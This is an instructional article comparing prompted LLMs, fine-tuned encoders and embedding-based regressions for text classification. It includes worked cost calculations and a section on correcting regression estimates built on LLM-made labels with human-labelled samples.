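Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that LLMs already have a good general notion of sentiment, whereas genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines. Social scientists write such guidelines in a codebook, which defines the categories and the boundaries between them.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested this explanation more widely. They replaced the methods in 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, a commercial decision model, giving it each paper's label definitions but no examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had learned from the paper's labels. It did as well or better on 5 of 6 tasks with two labels and on none of the 5 with more than 300. The researchers deliberately included many hard tasks,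 so these shares would probably be higher in a random selection.

Eighteen of Jev's 34 shortfalls were attributed to annotation conventions that the label name does not state. This count is approximate, because an LLM drafted the diagnoses and one of the paper's authors checked them. In a set of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Adding sentences that stated the conventions raised Jev's scores by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for a full rewrite of the questions using labelled data, so conventions may be only part of the explanation.

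*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri et al., 2026) describes the same problem in a test on survey answers at Walmart. GPT-3.5 classified the answer "snack" as no complaint, whereas the company's coders and a trained RoBERTa model filed such answers under employee benefits.

Residual categories such as "other" and "none of these" are hard for a similar reason, although some newer models handle them. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) reports that most decision models recognised 6% to 27% of customer requests with no clear purpose, while Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 85%.

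### How many labels a classifier needs

A trained classifier needs enough examples of every category, so rare categories require labeling a lot of text. If 1% of complaints concern allergic reactions, the retailer has to read about 5,000 random complaints to find 50 about them.

The number of labels needed varies greatly between tasks. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on growing numbers of labelled texts and recorded when it overtook Jev. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels for hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 for one set of requests to a virtual assistant. On another such set, it never clearly overtook Jev, even with all the training data.

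Fine-tuning a larger model makes better use of a few hundred labels than fine-tuning an encoder. Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods 500 training labels, and a few hundred more for choosing between versions, on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. A fine-tuned encoder closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev and the published method. Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights in Qwen3.8-27B, an open LLM, closed 97%. Labels can also improve prompting without training the model. Using them to rewrite Jev's questions and correct its probabilities closed 72% of the gap, at a median cost of $1.66 for the search.

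Training only a small classifier on top of an encoder with fixed weights takes even less compute, but *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) found that it did not reliably beat prompting, whereas full fine-tuning did.

### Languages with little training text

LLMs lose some accuracy outside English. In the South Slavic study, their macro-F1 was 2 to 7 points lower than in English on sentiment and 3 to 10 points lower on policy topics. The losses can be larger in a language that was rare or absent in an LLM's training text. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested 55 open LLMs on Maltese, and small fine-tuned models beat them on nearly every task. Sentiment was again the exception, with some LLMs beating one of the fine-tuned models. Exposure to Maltese in training mattered more than model size. The LLMs had at most 15 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier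 models.

### Examples in the prompt

Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt sometimes helps. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) tested this in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* on four well-known English benchmarks, where the encoders were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 texts.

| Macro-F1, % | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with examples | Best fine-tuned encoder |
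|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 96.5 | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| Sentiment of short phrases (SST-2) | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 91.4 | 90.6 | 94.6 |

Adding examples to the prompt brought Claude level with the encoder on short phrases, made no difference on film reviews and slightly reduced its score on news topics. The examples also made the prompts two to three times as long, which raised the price. All of these datasets are old and public, so contamination may have raised Claude's scores. A handful of examples can show the format and a few borderline decisions, but showing the boundaries between many categories takes more examples.

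### What newer models change

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) repeated a large 2023 evaluation with 19 newer LLMs, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used the original test texts, and its prompts contained no examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores multiplied by 100 for some of the 18 tasks.

| Task | Random guessing | RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | Best of 19 LLMs (2026) |
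|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of figurative language | 25.0 | 99.2 | 17.5 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 71.6 | 50.6 | 61.9 |
| Type of implicit hate | 16.7 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 59.7 |
| Empathy in peer support | 33.3 | 71.6 | 6.4 | 31.4 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 81.6 | 26.9 | 83.9 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 36.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 50.0 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 75.0 |

The LLMs have improved greatly on some tasks, though several of GPT-4's scores are below random guessing, which suggests unusable replies as well as wrong ones. At least one of the 2026 LLMs beat RoBERTa on eight or more of the 18 tasks, but in some of those cases RoBERTa's training had failed. On persuasion, for example, RoBERTa scored 33.3, the score a model gets by giving every text the same label when two categories are equally common. Picking the best of 19 LLMs for each task after seeing the results also favours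 the LLMs.

On empathy, no LLM did better than guessing, while RoBERTa scored 71.6. The coders evidently followed rules that the models could not infer from the prompt, and three years of progress had not solved this problem.

### A break-even calculation

Both pipelines need category definitions and a labelled test set. The trained classifier also needs training labels, which are usually its largest cost. Mathur and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labelling about 30,000 short survey answers would cost $11,000, or 37 cents each. At that rate, labelling 1,000 training complaints would cost the retailer $370. Fine-tuning an encoder adds about $10, based on the $5 to $15 that Meher paid. Running the classifier on a rented server costs about 1 cent per 1,000 texts, and Valdes Gonzalez measured 0.5 to 3.3 cents.

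The LLM has almost no fixed cost, but each text costs money to classify. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a 350-token prompt and a 30-token reply cost $0.0005 at Meher's February 2026 prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The break-even number of texts is the classifier's fixed cost divided by the saving per text. Here that is $380 / ($0.00050 − $0.00001), or about 780,000 texts.

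| Prompted model | Price per 1,000 texts | Break-even if the retailer has to label 1,000 texts | Break-even if it already has the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April 2026 price) | $1.50 | 255,000 texts | 6,700 texts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (February 2026 price) | $0.50 | 780,000 texts | 20,000 texts |
| Jev (autumn 2026, median in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests) | $0.05 | 9.5 million texts | 250,000 texts |

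Classifying the retailer's 6,000 complaints with Haiku would cost $3, so the retailer has no reason to train a classifier to save money, but it might train one for accuracy. If the trained classifier were right 10 percentage points more often, it would label 600 more complaints correctly, and labeling errors can distort any later estimate that uses the labels.

Providers charge for the tokens an LLM writes before it answers, so reasoning can change the result. If Sonnet wrote 500 extra tokens per complaint, the price would rise to $9 per 1,000 texts and the break-even would fall to about 42,000 texts. Meher also warns that researchers often rerun a prompt many times while developing it, at 5 to 20 times the cost of a single pass. Testing draft prompts on a few hundred texts avoids most of that added cost.

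The trained classifier is also much faster. In the South Slavic study it took 0.02 seconds per speech, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most LLMs and 5.5 seconds for GPT-5. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues describe most LLMs as three to seven times slower, but dividing their reported times gives 30 to 70. The classifier would take two minutes to process 6,000 complaints, and GPT-5 would take about nine hours unless the retailer sent many requests at once. A classifier on the retailer's own computer keeps customers' complaints private and stays the same until the retailer changes it.

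### Combining the two

A cascade classifies every text with a cheap model and sends only the uncertain ones to an expensive model. Suppose Jev classifies all the complaints at $0.05 per 1,000, and Haiku, at $0.50 per 1,000, reclassifies the 30% on which Jev is least confident. The total is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50 = $0.20 per 1,000, less than half the price of using Haiku for everything.

At Walmart, RoBERTa classified survey answers into 16 topics, and GPT-3.5 classified those for which RoBERTa's highest probability was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5%, compared with 96% for RoBERTa alone and 83% for GPT-3.5 alone, and used 4.4% of the LLM budget needed for GPT-3.5 alone. The budget figure excludes the cost of the 30,000 human labels. GPT-3.5 improved the result despite being the weaker model because it classified only RoBERTa's low-confidence texts. Ibrahim and Zaki found that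 passing Jev's low-confidence cases to an LLM matched or beat the LLM alone at a quarter to half of its cost.

A cascade works only if the cheap model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. On the empathy task, Jev was at least 90% confident about many texts but labelled only 38% of them correctly, so a cascade would have accepted its wrong labels. *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026), a system for judging search advertisements, corrects the confidence scores separately for each category, which requires labelled texts. The retailer can check its own cascade by labelling a random sample of the complaints that the cheap model kept.

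An LLM can also label a few thousand texts to train an encoder, which then classifies the rest quickly and cheaply. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues recommend this when human labels are too expensive. The encoder will tend to learn the LLM's systematic mistakes, so this method suits categories that the LLM already labels accurately.

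## Using the language model only to turn text into features

The retailer can use a language model only to turn each complaint into numeric features, called embeddings, and then fit an ordinary logistic regression to them. With 100 labelled texts per task, this method was more accurate on average than a prompted GPT-4 across 17 simple classification tasks. It helps less when the data are already numeric, because boosted trees trained on the original columns do nearly as well as models trained on embeddings.

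### Why separate the language from the statistics

LLMs are better at reading text than at long calculations, so some practitioners use them only for reading. In *Q&A*, Skycak recommends splitting a pipeline into language steps for the LLM and mathematical steps for ordinary code. In Skycak's experience, this makes errors much rarer because the prompts are fewer and simpler. Amstat News (2025), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, describes a similar division in clinical trials, where software extracts terms such as "nausea" from long notes on side effects and statisticians then run the formal analysis.

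An ordinary fitted model then makes the predictions. The retailer can measure the model's error on the 300 test complaints, and the same features always produce the same probability. With only a few features, a standard logistic regression also gives a standard error for each coefficient, so the retailer can test whether customers who ask for a refund leave more often.

The method needs labelled texts, but so does any serious check of a prompted LLM. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, calculate that if a classifier labels 75 of 100 texts correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 18 percentage points wide. With 250 texts and the same accuracy, it is still 11 points wide. The labels used to check an LLM could also be used to train a model through cross-validation, which repeats the training with a different part of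 the labelled texts held out for testing each time, as in the Reddit study.

The strictest version of this approach uses only the language model's tokeniser and never runs the neural network. Looser versions run the network but take from it only embeddings, extracted fields or ideas for new columns.

### Counting tokens

The tokeniser splits each training complaint into tokens, and a program counts them in a table with one row per complaint and one column per token. Very rare and very common tokens carry little information about the category, so analysts usually drop both. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), for example, kept up to 20,000 words and short phrases that appeared in at least five bug reports but in no more than 75% of all reports.

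The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies a token's count by the logarithm of the number of training texts divided by the number that contain the token. If all 600 training complaints contain "the", 60 contain "refund" and 6 contain "rash", the multipliers are log 1 = 0, log 10 = 2.3 and log 100 = 4.6. The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) tells analysts to compute the vocabulary and these multipliers from the training texts alone, so that the model gets no information from the test texts.

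The table can easily have more columns than rows. A plain logistic regression could then fit the training labels perfectly by giving huge weights to tokens that happen to appear in the right complaints. A penalised logistic regression avoids this by minimising

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + *λ* Σ *w*²

where *y* is the label (0 or 1), *p* the fitted probability and *w* the weight of each token. Large weights now have to improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. The analyst tries several values of *λ* and keeps the one that predicts best on validation data. *Evaluating Subword Tokenization Techniques for Bengali* (2025) follows these steps with the output of several tokenisers, counting single tokens and neighbouring pairs.

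Suppose the retailer's model predicts whether a customer will leave. It has an intercept of −0.5 and weights of 0.8 for "late", 1.2 for "refund", −1.0 for "thanks" and zero for everything else. To keep the arithmetic simple, the features are plain word counts. The probability that the customer will leave is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the intercept plus each word's weight times its count.

| Complaint | Sum | Probability of leaving |
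|---|---|---|
| "late refund" | −0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "late refund thanks" | −0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "not late" | −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 | 0.57 |
| "thanks" | −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

Each weight can be interpreted directly. Adding "refund" to a complaint multiplies the odds of leaving by e^1.2, or about 3.3, whatever else the complaint contains. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used word-count models alongside embedding models because people can interpret the word-count models' coefficients.

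The model in the example also gives "not late" the same probability as "late", because it has no weight for "not". Adding columns for pairs of neighbouring tokens would let it learn a separate weight for "not late". A harder problem to fix is that "late", "delayed" and "still waiting" are unrelated columns, so the model can learn about each phrase only from labelled complaints that contain it.

A classifier based on word counts can come close to a neural network when particular words mark the categories. *Baszta* (2026), a project to detect harmful text in Polish, compared a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and character sequences with a fine-tuned encoder. On the validation data, the regression scored 0.868 and the encoder 0.911. The researchers had tuned the regression's decision thresholds on the same data, which probably inflated its score there. On texts from another source,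 the regression scored 0.462 and the encoder 0.496. The regression trained in seconds on an ordinary processor.

### From text to an embedding

An embedding can place "delayed" close to "late" even if only one of them appears in the labelled complaints. The language model computes a list of numbers for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, and a program usually averages these lists to get the text's embedding. If the lists had only two numbers, with (0.9, 0.1) for "late" and (0.3, 0.7) for "refund", the embedding of "late refund" would be (0.6, 0.4). Real embeddings are much longer, and even Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model, produces 1,024 numbers per text. Developers train such models further to move the embeddings of related texts closer together.

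Many analysts then shorten the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the columns with fewer weighted sums of them, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between texts as possible. Finally, they fit a logistic regression or another supervised model to these sums.

Buckmann and Hill add a question to each text, such as whether a sentence of financial news is positive, negative or neutral. Instead of averaging over tokens, they use as features the 4,096 numbers from which Llama 2 7B would have computed the first token of its answer. In the two datasets where they varied the wording, leaving out the question lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 when there were few training examples.

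With 4,096 columns and only a few labelled rows, some columns are likely to match the outcome by chance. Suppose the retailer has five labelled complaints from customers who left and five from customers who stayed. Sorting the ten complaints by a column of random numbers gives one of 252 equally likely orders of "left" and "stayed", and two of these separate the groups perfectly. About 33 of 4,096 random columns (4,096 × 2 / 252) would therefore seem to predict the outcome perfectly.

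Buckmann and Hill cite this calculation to explain their surprise that the method works with so few labels. They attribute this to the high correlation between the columns of a real embedding. With the question added, ten principal components captured 58% to 79% of the variation. The penalty also spreads the weight over many similar columns instead of concentrating it on a few that fit by chance.

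### Counts, embeddings, fine-tuning and prompts on the same data

Buckmann and Hill tested their method on 17 tasks with two to four categories, including spam, irony and the sentiment of financial news.

| Method | Labelled examples for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression on Llama 2 7B embeddings | 10 | 0.69 |
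| | 30 | 0.75 |
| | 100 | 0.80 |
| | 400 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002 | 100 | 0.75 |

Llama 2's embeddings evidently contain much more information about the categories than its answers do. The regression eventually beat GPT-4 on 13 of the 17 tasks. On the hardest task, judging whether central bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, GPT-4 still led by 0.67 to 0.63 after 400 examples. Buckmann and Hill ran the tests in late 2023, and a current LLM would probably beat GPT-4's scores on several of these tasks without any labels.

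*Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* compares frozen embeddings, fine-tuning and prompting on the same test sentences. The task is to identify citation intent, the reason one scientific paper cites another, such as to give background or to use its method. SciBERT is an encoder pretrained on scientific text, and SPECTER is SciBERT trained further on which papers cite each other. For the frozen versions, the researchers trained only a small network on the encoder's embeddings. For the fine-tuned versions, they also trained the encoder's last two layers.

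| Macro-F1 | ACL-ARC (6 categories, 92 test sentences) | SciCite (3 categories, 1,466 test sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted LLM, gpt-oss-20b | 0.617 | 0.758 |
| SPECTER, frozen | 0.520 (0.499–0.533) | 0.763 |
| SciBERT, frozen | 0.668 (0.595–0.709) | 0.834 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned | 0.686 (0.646–0.746) | 0.841 |
| SPECTER, fine-tuned | 0.701 (0.639–0.757) | 0.852 |

The brackets show the range over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Every fine-tuned run beat the best prompt, but frozen SciBERT on ACL-ARC beat it in only some runs. On SciCite, frozen SciBERT beat frozen SPECTER by 0.071, but fine-tuning put SPECTER ahead by adding 0.089 to its score and 0.007 to SciBERT's. SPECTER's extra training may have made its embeddings reflect a paper's topic more than the reason for citing it.

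The ACL-ARC figures are fragile because only four of the 92 sentences cite a paper to extend its work, yet that category makes up a sixth of the macro-F1 score. All eight LLMs were open models with at most 20 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how well a frontier LLM would do. But the researchers reported the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the test scores, which favours prompting.

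*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) included stronger LLMs and compared ten LLMs with nearest-neighbour classifiers built on embeddings from 26 models. On eight classification tasks, the best embedding model averaged 90.8% and the best LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85.2%. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had all the training labels, while the LLMs had none. Giving Gemini 3 Flash five examples did not close the gap.

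Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the benchmark's 37 tasks cost $154, compared with 11 cents for an embedding model with almost the same overall score. LLMs were clearly better only at retrieval (finding the documents that answer a question).

### What is lost with embeddings

A retailer can learn something about its customers from the weight on "refund" but not from the weight on the 17th component of an embedding. Analysts can recover part of the meaning by deleting one word at a time and measuring how much the predicted log-odds change. Buckmann and Hill compared such scores with their own judgements of which words made 30 financial sentences positive or negative. The rank correlation with one annotator's judgements was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 for whole phrases. Deleting a single word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which may explain the difference.

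Contamination can affect embedding models too. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models had trained on data that overlap with the benchmark's subjects and categories, so part of the 5.6-point lead comes from familiarity with those subjects and categories.

A provider can also replace or withdraw a hosted embedding model. The fitted weights apply only to the version that produced the training embeddings, since the 17th number in a new version's embeddings may represent something different. The retailer would then have to embed all its labelled complaints again and refit the regression. Buckmann and Hill list this risk as a reason to run a small model locally, and the citation-intent researchers ran theirs locally partly to avoid unannounced changes.

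### Do embeddings of numbers beat the numbers?

Some researchers convert table rows to text and embed them, hoping that the language model's knowledge will help. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) tested this in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, using 676,782 French motor insurance policies. They turned nine facts about each policy, such as the driver's age and the car's power, into a short description. They then embedded the descriptions, reduced the embeddings by PCA, and fitted a Poisson regression, the standard model for counts, to predict the number of claims.

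The table gives the error on 100,000 other policies with either 48 engineered columns or 48 embedding components. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko think a 1% reduction in error could be valuable to an insurer.

| Features | Model | 5,000 training rows | 50,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original columns | Poisson regression | 0.3393 | 0.3218 | 0.3211 |
| Original columns | XGBoost | 0.3254 | 0.3188 | 0.3145 |
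| Gemini embeddings | Poisson regression | 0.3226 | 0.3174 | 0.3169 |
| Gemini embeddings | XGBoost | 0.3191 | 0.3179 | 0.3269 |
| Qwen embeddings | Poisson regression | 0.3325 | 0.3265 | 0.3258 |
| Qwen embeddings | XGBoost | 0.3304 | 0.3215 | 0.3142 |

Gemini embeddings improved the Poisson regression at every dataset size. A plain regression cannot learn by itself that a young driver in a powerful car is riskier than the separate effects of age and power would predict, but an embedding may already reflect the combination. XGBoost can learn such combinations from the original columns, so embeddings gave it at most a small advantage. A regression on 192 components of a larger Qwen model's embeddings had the lowest error, 0.3120, at 500,000 rows.

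With 500 training rows, the error was 1.208 for the original columns and 0.359 for the best embeddings. The original columns required 48 coefficients, far too many to estimate from the roughly 27 claims in 500 policies, whereas the best embedding model used 12 components. With 48 components, the same embeddings had an error of 1.647, and with 192 the regression gave no usable result. An analyst with 500 rows would normally use fewer of the original columns or penalise the weights.

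The wording of the descriptions also affected the results. At 500,000 rows, the error of the small Qwen model ranged from 0.3206, when the text used phrases such as "high-density urban area", to 0.3279, when it listed bare names and values. An ordinary regression on the original columns had an error of 0.3211, so the wording determined whether the Qwen model beat it, although Blier-Wong and Kusmenko call these differences small. Leaving the driver's age out of the description slightly improved the predictions, although age is known to matter in these data. Removing one fact changes the whole embedding, so the resulting change in error doesn't measure that fact's importance.

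Other studies also find that embeddings help weaker models most. *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that embeddings greatly improved a support vector machine classifier but improved XGBoost only a little. *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (2025) reports that embeddings improved neural networks for tables, though these networks generally still trailed non-neural methods. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that nearest neighbours did much better on embeddings than on raw values when there were very few labels. Those embeddings came from Tabula-8B, whose training data included some public test tables.

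The clearest advantage of embedded text over raw numbers is in *CRUX* (2026), which predicts lung cancer survival. On patients from other institutions, models trained on four clinical variables scored at most 0.689 on a ranking measure, while a model using the same variables as embedded text scored 0.732. Age alone scored 0.657.

### Extracted fields

The LLM can return named fields instead of an embedding. For each complaint, the retailer might ask the LLM whether the customer wants a refund, mentions a competitor or has written before about the same order. The answers become columns beside the days late and the order value. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Generative AI Can Support Advanced Analytics Practice* recommends this for predicting which customers will leave, because reviews have predictive value but take a lot of work to put into a usable form.

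A model with five such fields needs far fewer labelled rows than one with 1,024 embedding columns, and the retailer can explain what each coefficient means. An employee can check each field against the complaints. However, the model can use only what somebody thought to ask about. If customers leave because of a rude courier and no field records rudeness, that information is lost, whereas an embedding might have kept it.

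The retailer should save the extracted values, since a second run might return different ones. Turnbull (2025), in *zero shot not free lunch*, suggests storing LLM outputs so that many small models can reuse them, and using the LLM's probability for each topic as a feature instead of only its chosen topic. The text must also predate the outcome. If an employee later added "account closed" to a complaint, the extracted fields could reveal the outcome. Mistakes in the fields also bias the regression's coefficients unless the analyst corrects for them.

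### Features that an LLM proposes

An LLM can also generate new columns calculated from existing ones, without reading the text of any complaint. The program sends it the column names, a description of the task and perhaps a few sample rows. The LLM might return "days late × earlier complaints" and the line of code that computes it. The program adds the column, retrains the supervised model, and keeps the column only if the validation error falls. It then prompts the LLM for another column.

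*LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 15 such methods and found that eight used this one-at-a-time procedure. Another procedure collects all the proposals before choosing among them. Finding the best subset exactly takes a lot of computation, because 20 proposed columns have more than a million possible subsets and each needs its own trained model. More elaborate prompting explored more options, but with diminishing returns for the extra queries.

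Checking the code is comparatively easy. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) reports that 92.6% of the feature code its LLM wrote ran successfully. Its program catches errors and ignores any line that would delete a column.

The gains are modest. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that CAAFE, an early system of this kind, raised the average ranking score from 0.79 to 0.82 on 14 tables. It also notes that experts often find such features hard to interpret or check. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026), methods using GPT-4o generally beat automatic methods without an LLM on 13 datasets, and feedback from people further improved the paper's own method on most tasks.

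Testing many columns on the same validation rows can let in useless ones. Suppose each useless column changes 10 of 300 validation predictions, and each change is equally likely to correct a mistake or cause one. The net change in errors then has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2. The best of 50 useless columns would typically remove about seven errors, an apparent gain in accuracy of more than 2 percentage points. *MedFeat* (2026), a system for medical data, makes it even easier for useless columns to get in. Because validation scores are noisy, it accepts new columns even if they lower the score, as long as the drop is within a set tolerance. Whichever rule the retailer uses, it should measure the final error on test rows that were not used to choose the columns.

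## Using model-made labels in a regression

Once an LLM has labelled the complaints, the retailer can use the labels to test, for example, whether complaints sent by email concern late delivery more often than those sent through the web form. Labels that are 90% accurate can still produce a wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval if the LLM makes more mistakes on one group than on the other. The retailer can correct the estimate by having people label a random sample of the same complaints. The corrected estimate is often more precise than one from the human labels alone, but the gain is much smaller than one would expect from the number of LLM labels.

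### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Sensitivity is the share of the true late-delivery complaints that the LLM labels as late delivery. Specificity is the share of the other complaints that it correctly leaves out. If the true share of late-delivery complaints in a group is *p*, the LLM's labels show a share of

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) = (1 − specificity) + *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

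If both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, the first term on the right cancels when the retailer subtracts one share from the other. The observed difference is then the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If both rates are 0.9, the factor is 0.8, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. To detect this difference as reliably as with perfect labels, the retailer would need about 1.6 times as many complaints (1 / 0.8²).

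Medical statisticians call this bias towards the null. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes it in trials that classify patients as responders or non-responders, where it makes treatments look less effective than they are.

Differences also shrink when the label is an explanatory variable. Suppose 30% of complaints concern damaged goods, and 40% of those customers leave, compared with 20% of the others. If the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, only 79% of the complaints it labels "damaged goods" concern damage, as do about 5% of the rest. The share of customers who leave is then 35.9% in the "damaged goods" group and 20.9% in the other, a difference of 15 points instead of 20.

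### Unequal error rates create a difference

Suppose the retailer labels 2,000 complaints from the web form and 2,000 from email, and 30% of the complaints in each channel are about late delivery. The LLM's sensitivity is 0.9 for both channels. Its specificity is 0.95 for the form and 0.85 for email, perhaps because emails are longer and mention delivery dates in passing.

| | Web form | Email |
|---|---|---|
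| Late-delivery complaints that the LLM finds | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Other complaints that it wrongly labels late delivery | 70 of 1,400 | 210 of 1,400 |
| All complaints labelled late delivery | 610 | 750 |
| Observed share | 30.5% | 37.5% |

The labels are 90% accurate overall (93.5% for the form and 86.5% for email). The true difference between the channels is zero, but the difference in the labels is 7.0 points. Regressing the label on a column that is 1 for email and 0 for the form gives a coefficient of the same 7.0 points. The standard error is √(0.305 × 0.695 / 2,000 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 2,000), or 1.5 points, so *z* is about 4.7 and the p-value is about 3 in a million. As with simulated customers, a larger sample does not remove the false difference. With 20,000 complaints per channel instead of 2,000, *z* would be about 15.

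Errors can also be in the opposite direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated tests that detect the disease at different rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When sensitivity was 0.975 for the vaccinated and 0.925 for the unvaccinated, the estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high. When the two rates were swapped, it was 4% too low.

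An LLM's errors can differ between groups for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) matched each of 995 well-known people with four control names, so that the same text could appear under a famous or an unknown name. All three models tested followed the text when it contradicted what they had learned about the person in training. But when the text gave little evidence of an applicant's qualifications, a famous name raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points in one model and 0.28 in another. A researcher who used those ratings to compare famous and unknown applicants would find a difference that the documents do not support.

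Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, cite a 2025 result by Ludwig and colleagues that even an LLM with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate by any amount if its errors are related to the variables in the regression. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that LLMs disagree in systematic ways, so the size of the bias depends on which LLM the researcher chooses.

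The retailer can try to correct the shares by measuring the error rates and calculating the true share as (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With each channel's own rates, this gives 30% for both. If the retailer instead measures a single specificity of 0.90 on a mixed sample, it gets 25.6% for the form and 34.4% for email, which widens the false difference from 7.0 to 8.8 points. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of LLM labels for toxic comments, reports this kind of failure. Agreement with human labels did not reveal that the errors followed the pattern under study, and correcting for validated error rates did not fix the estimates. The study recommends validating on a sample that covers each part of that pattern.

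### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The analyst takes the LLM's average over a large set of texts and adds the average gap between human and LLM labels on a small random sample:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y* − *f*)

Here *f* is the LLM's label (0 or 1) and *Y* is the human label. The first sum covers the *N* texts that only the LLM has labelled, and the second covers the *n* texts that both have labelled. Because both sets come from the same population, the expected value of *f* cancels, leaving the expected value of *Y*, however inaccurate the LLM's labels are.

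The retailer draws 200 further complaints at random from each channel and has both an employee and the LLM label them. A real sample would vary, but on average the counts would be these:

| | Web form | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery according to the LLM, first 2,000 | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Late delivery according to the LLM, further 200 | 61 | 75 |
| Late delivery according to the employee, further 200 | 60 | 60 |
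| Average human-minus-LLM gap | −0.5 points | −7.5 points |
| Corrected share | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The variance of each corrected share is var(*Y* − *f*) / *n* + var(*f*) / *N*. The employee and the LLM disagree on 6.5% of the form complaints and 13.5% of the emails, so var(*Y* − *f*) is about 0.065 for the forms and 0.129 for the emails. With human labels alone, the variance is var(*Y*) / *n*, where var(*Y*) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The LLM's labels help because the gaps *Y* − *f* vary less than the human labels do.

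| Method | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 2,000 LLM labels per channel, uncorrected | 7.0 ± 2.9 points |
| 200 human labels per channel | 0 ± 9.0 points |
| LLM labels corrected with the 200 human labels | 0 ± 6.8 points |

With human labels alone, the retailer would need about 350 per channel to get an interval of 6.8 points. The uncorrected interval is much narrower, but it excludes the true value.

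The correction can also make an estimate less precise. If a category covers 2% of complaints, var(*Y*) is only about 0.02. An LLM that is wrong on 3% of complaints has a gap variance of about 0.03, so despite its 97% accuracy it adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (LLM average on the large set − LLM average on the human-labelled set)

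Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The program chooses λ from the data, which makes the interval at least as narrow as the one from human labels alone. In the retailer's example, the best values of λ are about 0.77 for the form and 0.61 for email, and they narrow the interval from ±6.8 to about ±6.0 points.

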